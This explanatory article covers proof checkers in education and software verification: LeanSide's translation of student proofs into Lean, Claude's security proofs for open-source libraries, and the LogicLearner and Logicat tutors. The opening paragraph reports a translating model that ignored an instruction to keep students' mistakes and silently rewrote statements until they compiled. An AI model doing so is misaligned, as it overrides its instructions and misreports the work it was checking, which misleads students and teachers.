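One common cause was Lean's feedback. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the Lean statement often wouldn't compile. The translating model then revised the statement until it compiled, silently correcting the student's error, even though Guo and colleagues had told it to preserve mistakes. The feedback that helps a model find a proof can therefore make its translations less accurate.

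When the translation was faithful, LeanSide wrongly rejected 4% of the correct steps and accepted only one incorrect step. It had classified that step as a repetition of a known fact, so it showed the student a mark of approval without sending the step to Lean.

A step can also pass for the wrong reason. One student found that a verified equation was true only because both sides were zero, and another found that LeanSide had used the final conclusion to prove a step leading to it. Both noticed the problem by reading comments in the Lean code. Students caught 83% of the translations that the experts judged bad. They were most likely to miss one when LeanSide had marked the step as correct.

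The same gap exists when a model writes a formal proof and an English explanation side by side, as in ProofGrid. The checker checks only the proof, so the explanation may describe a different argument, or one that doesn't work.

### Verified software

A proof about software can cover inputs that nobody has tested, but such proofs have taken a lot of work. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) cites an earlier project that needed 8.9 lines of proof for each line of code. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent 20 person-years proving it correct.

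In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes found bugs it had to fix before it could prove the property. One proof, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

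The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it doesn't show that the programs compute the right results. Still, it covers far more inputs than anyone could test one by one.

Software with correct proofs can still have bugs in parts the proofs don't cover. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an attack from earlier in 2026 on lean-zip, a file-compression library with correctness proofs in Lean. Automated testing with unusual inputs found two such bugs. One was in the library's archive-reading code, in a part whose behavior nobody had specified. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses, and a 156-byte file was enough to trigger it.

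### Logic tutors

Checkers are also useful for teaching students to write proofs themselves. Watt developed Logicat partly because students often learn about a mistake only days later, when they no longer remember why they made it. The program can check each step immediately, which also leaves human graders more time to judge a student's choice of method and explanation.

*LogicLearner* (Inamdar, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, built at Columbia University, that can also give hints. Students turn one Boolean formula into another by applying rules such as p→q ≡ ¬p∨q. After each step, the program generates every formula that a single rule could produce and checks whether the student's formula is among them. If a student is stuck, the program searches for a route to the target formula. It suggests only the next rule at first, then the next formula if the student asks again.

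Every rule works in both directions, so students can undo any step and the target always stays reachable. That makes the exercises more forgiving than general proofs, where a student can choose an intermediate goal that doesn't follow from the premises. Students in two semesters of a discrete mathematics course rated LogicLearner well in surveys, though surveys are weaker evidence of learning than exam results would be.

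LogicLearner doesn't use a language model to check steps or find hints, so it can't invent a rule. LeanSide accepts ordinary English, but this makes its feedback less dependable. Experts found that only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps (63%) correctly explained the student's mistake. Lean often rejected a step because it lacked a small detail that the student had considered too obvious to write down. Even so, 52 of the 87 revisions students made after feedback brought them closer to a proof.
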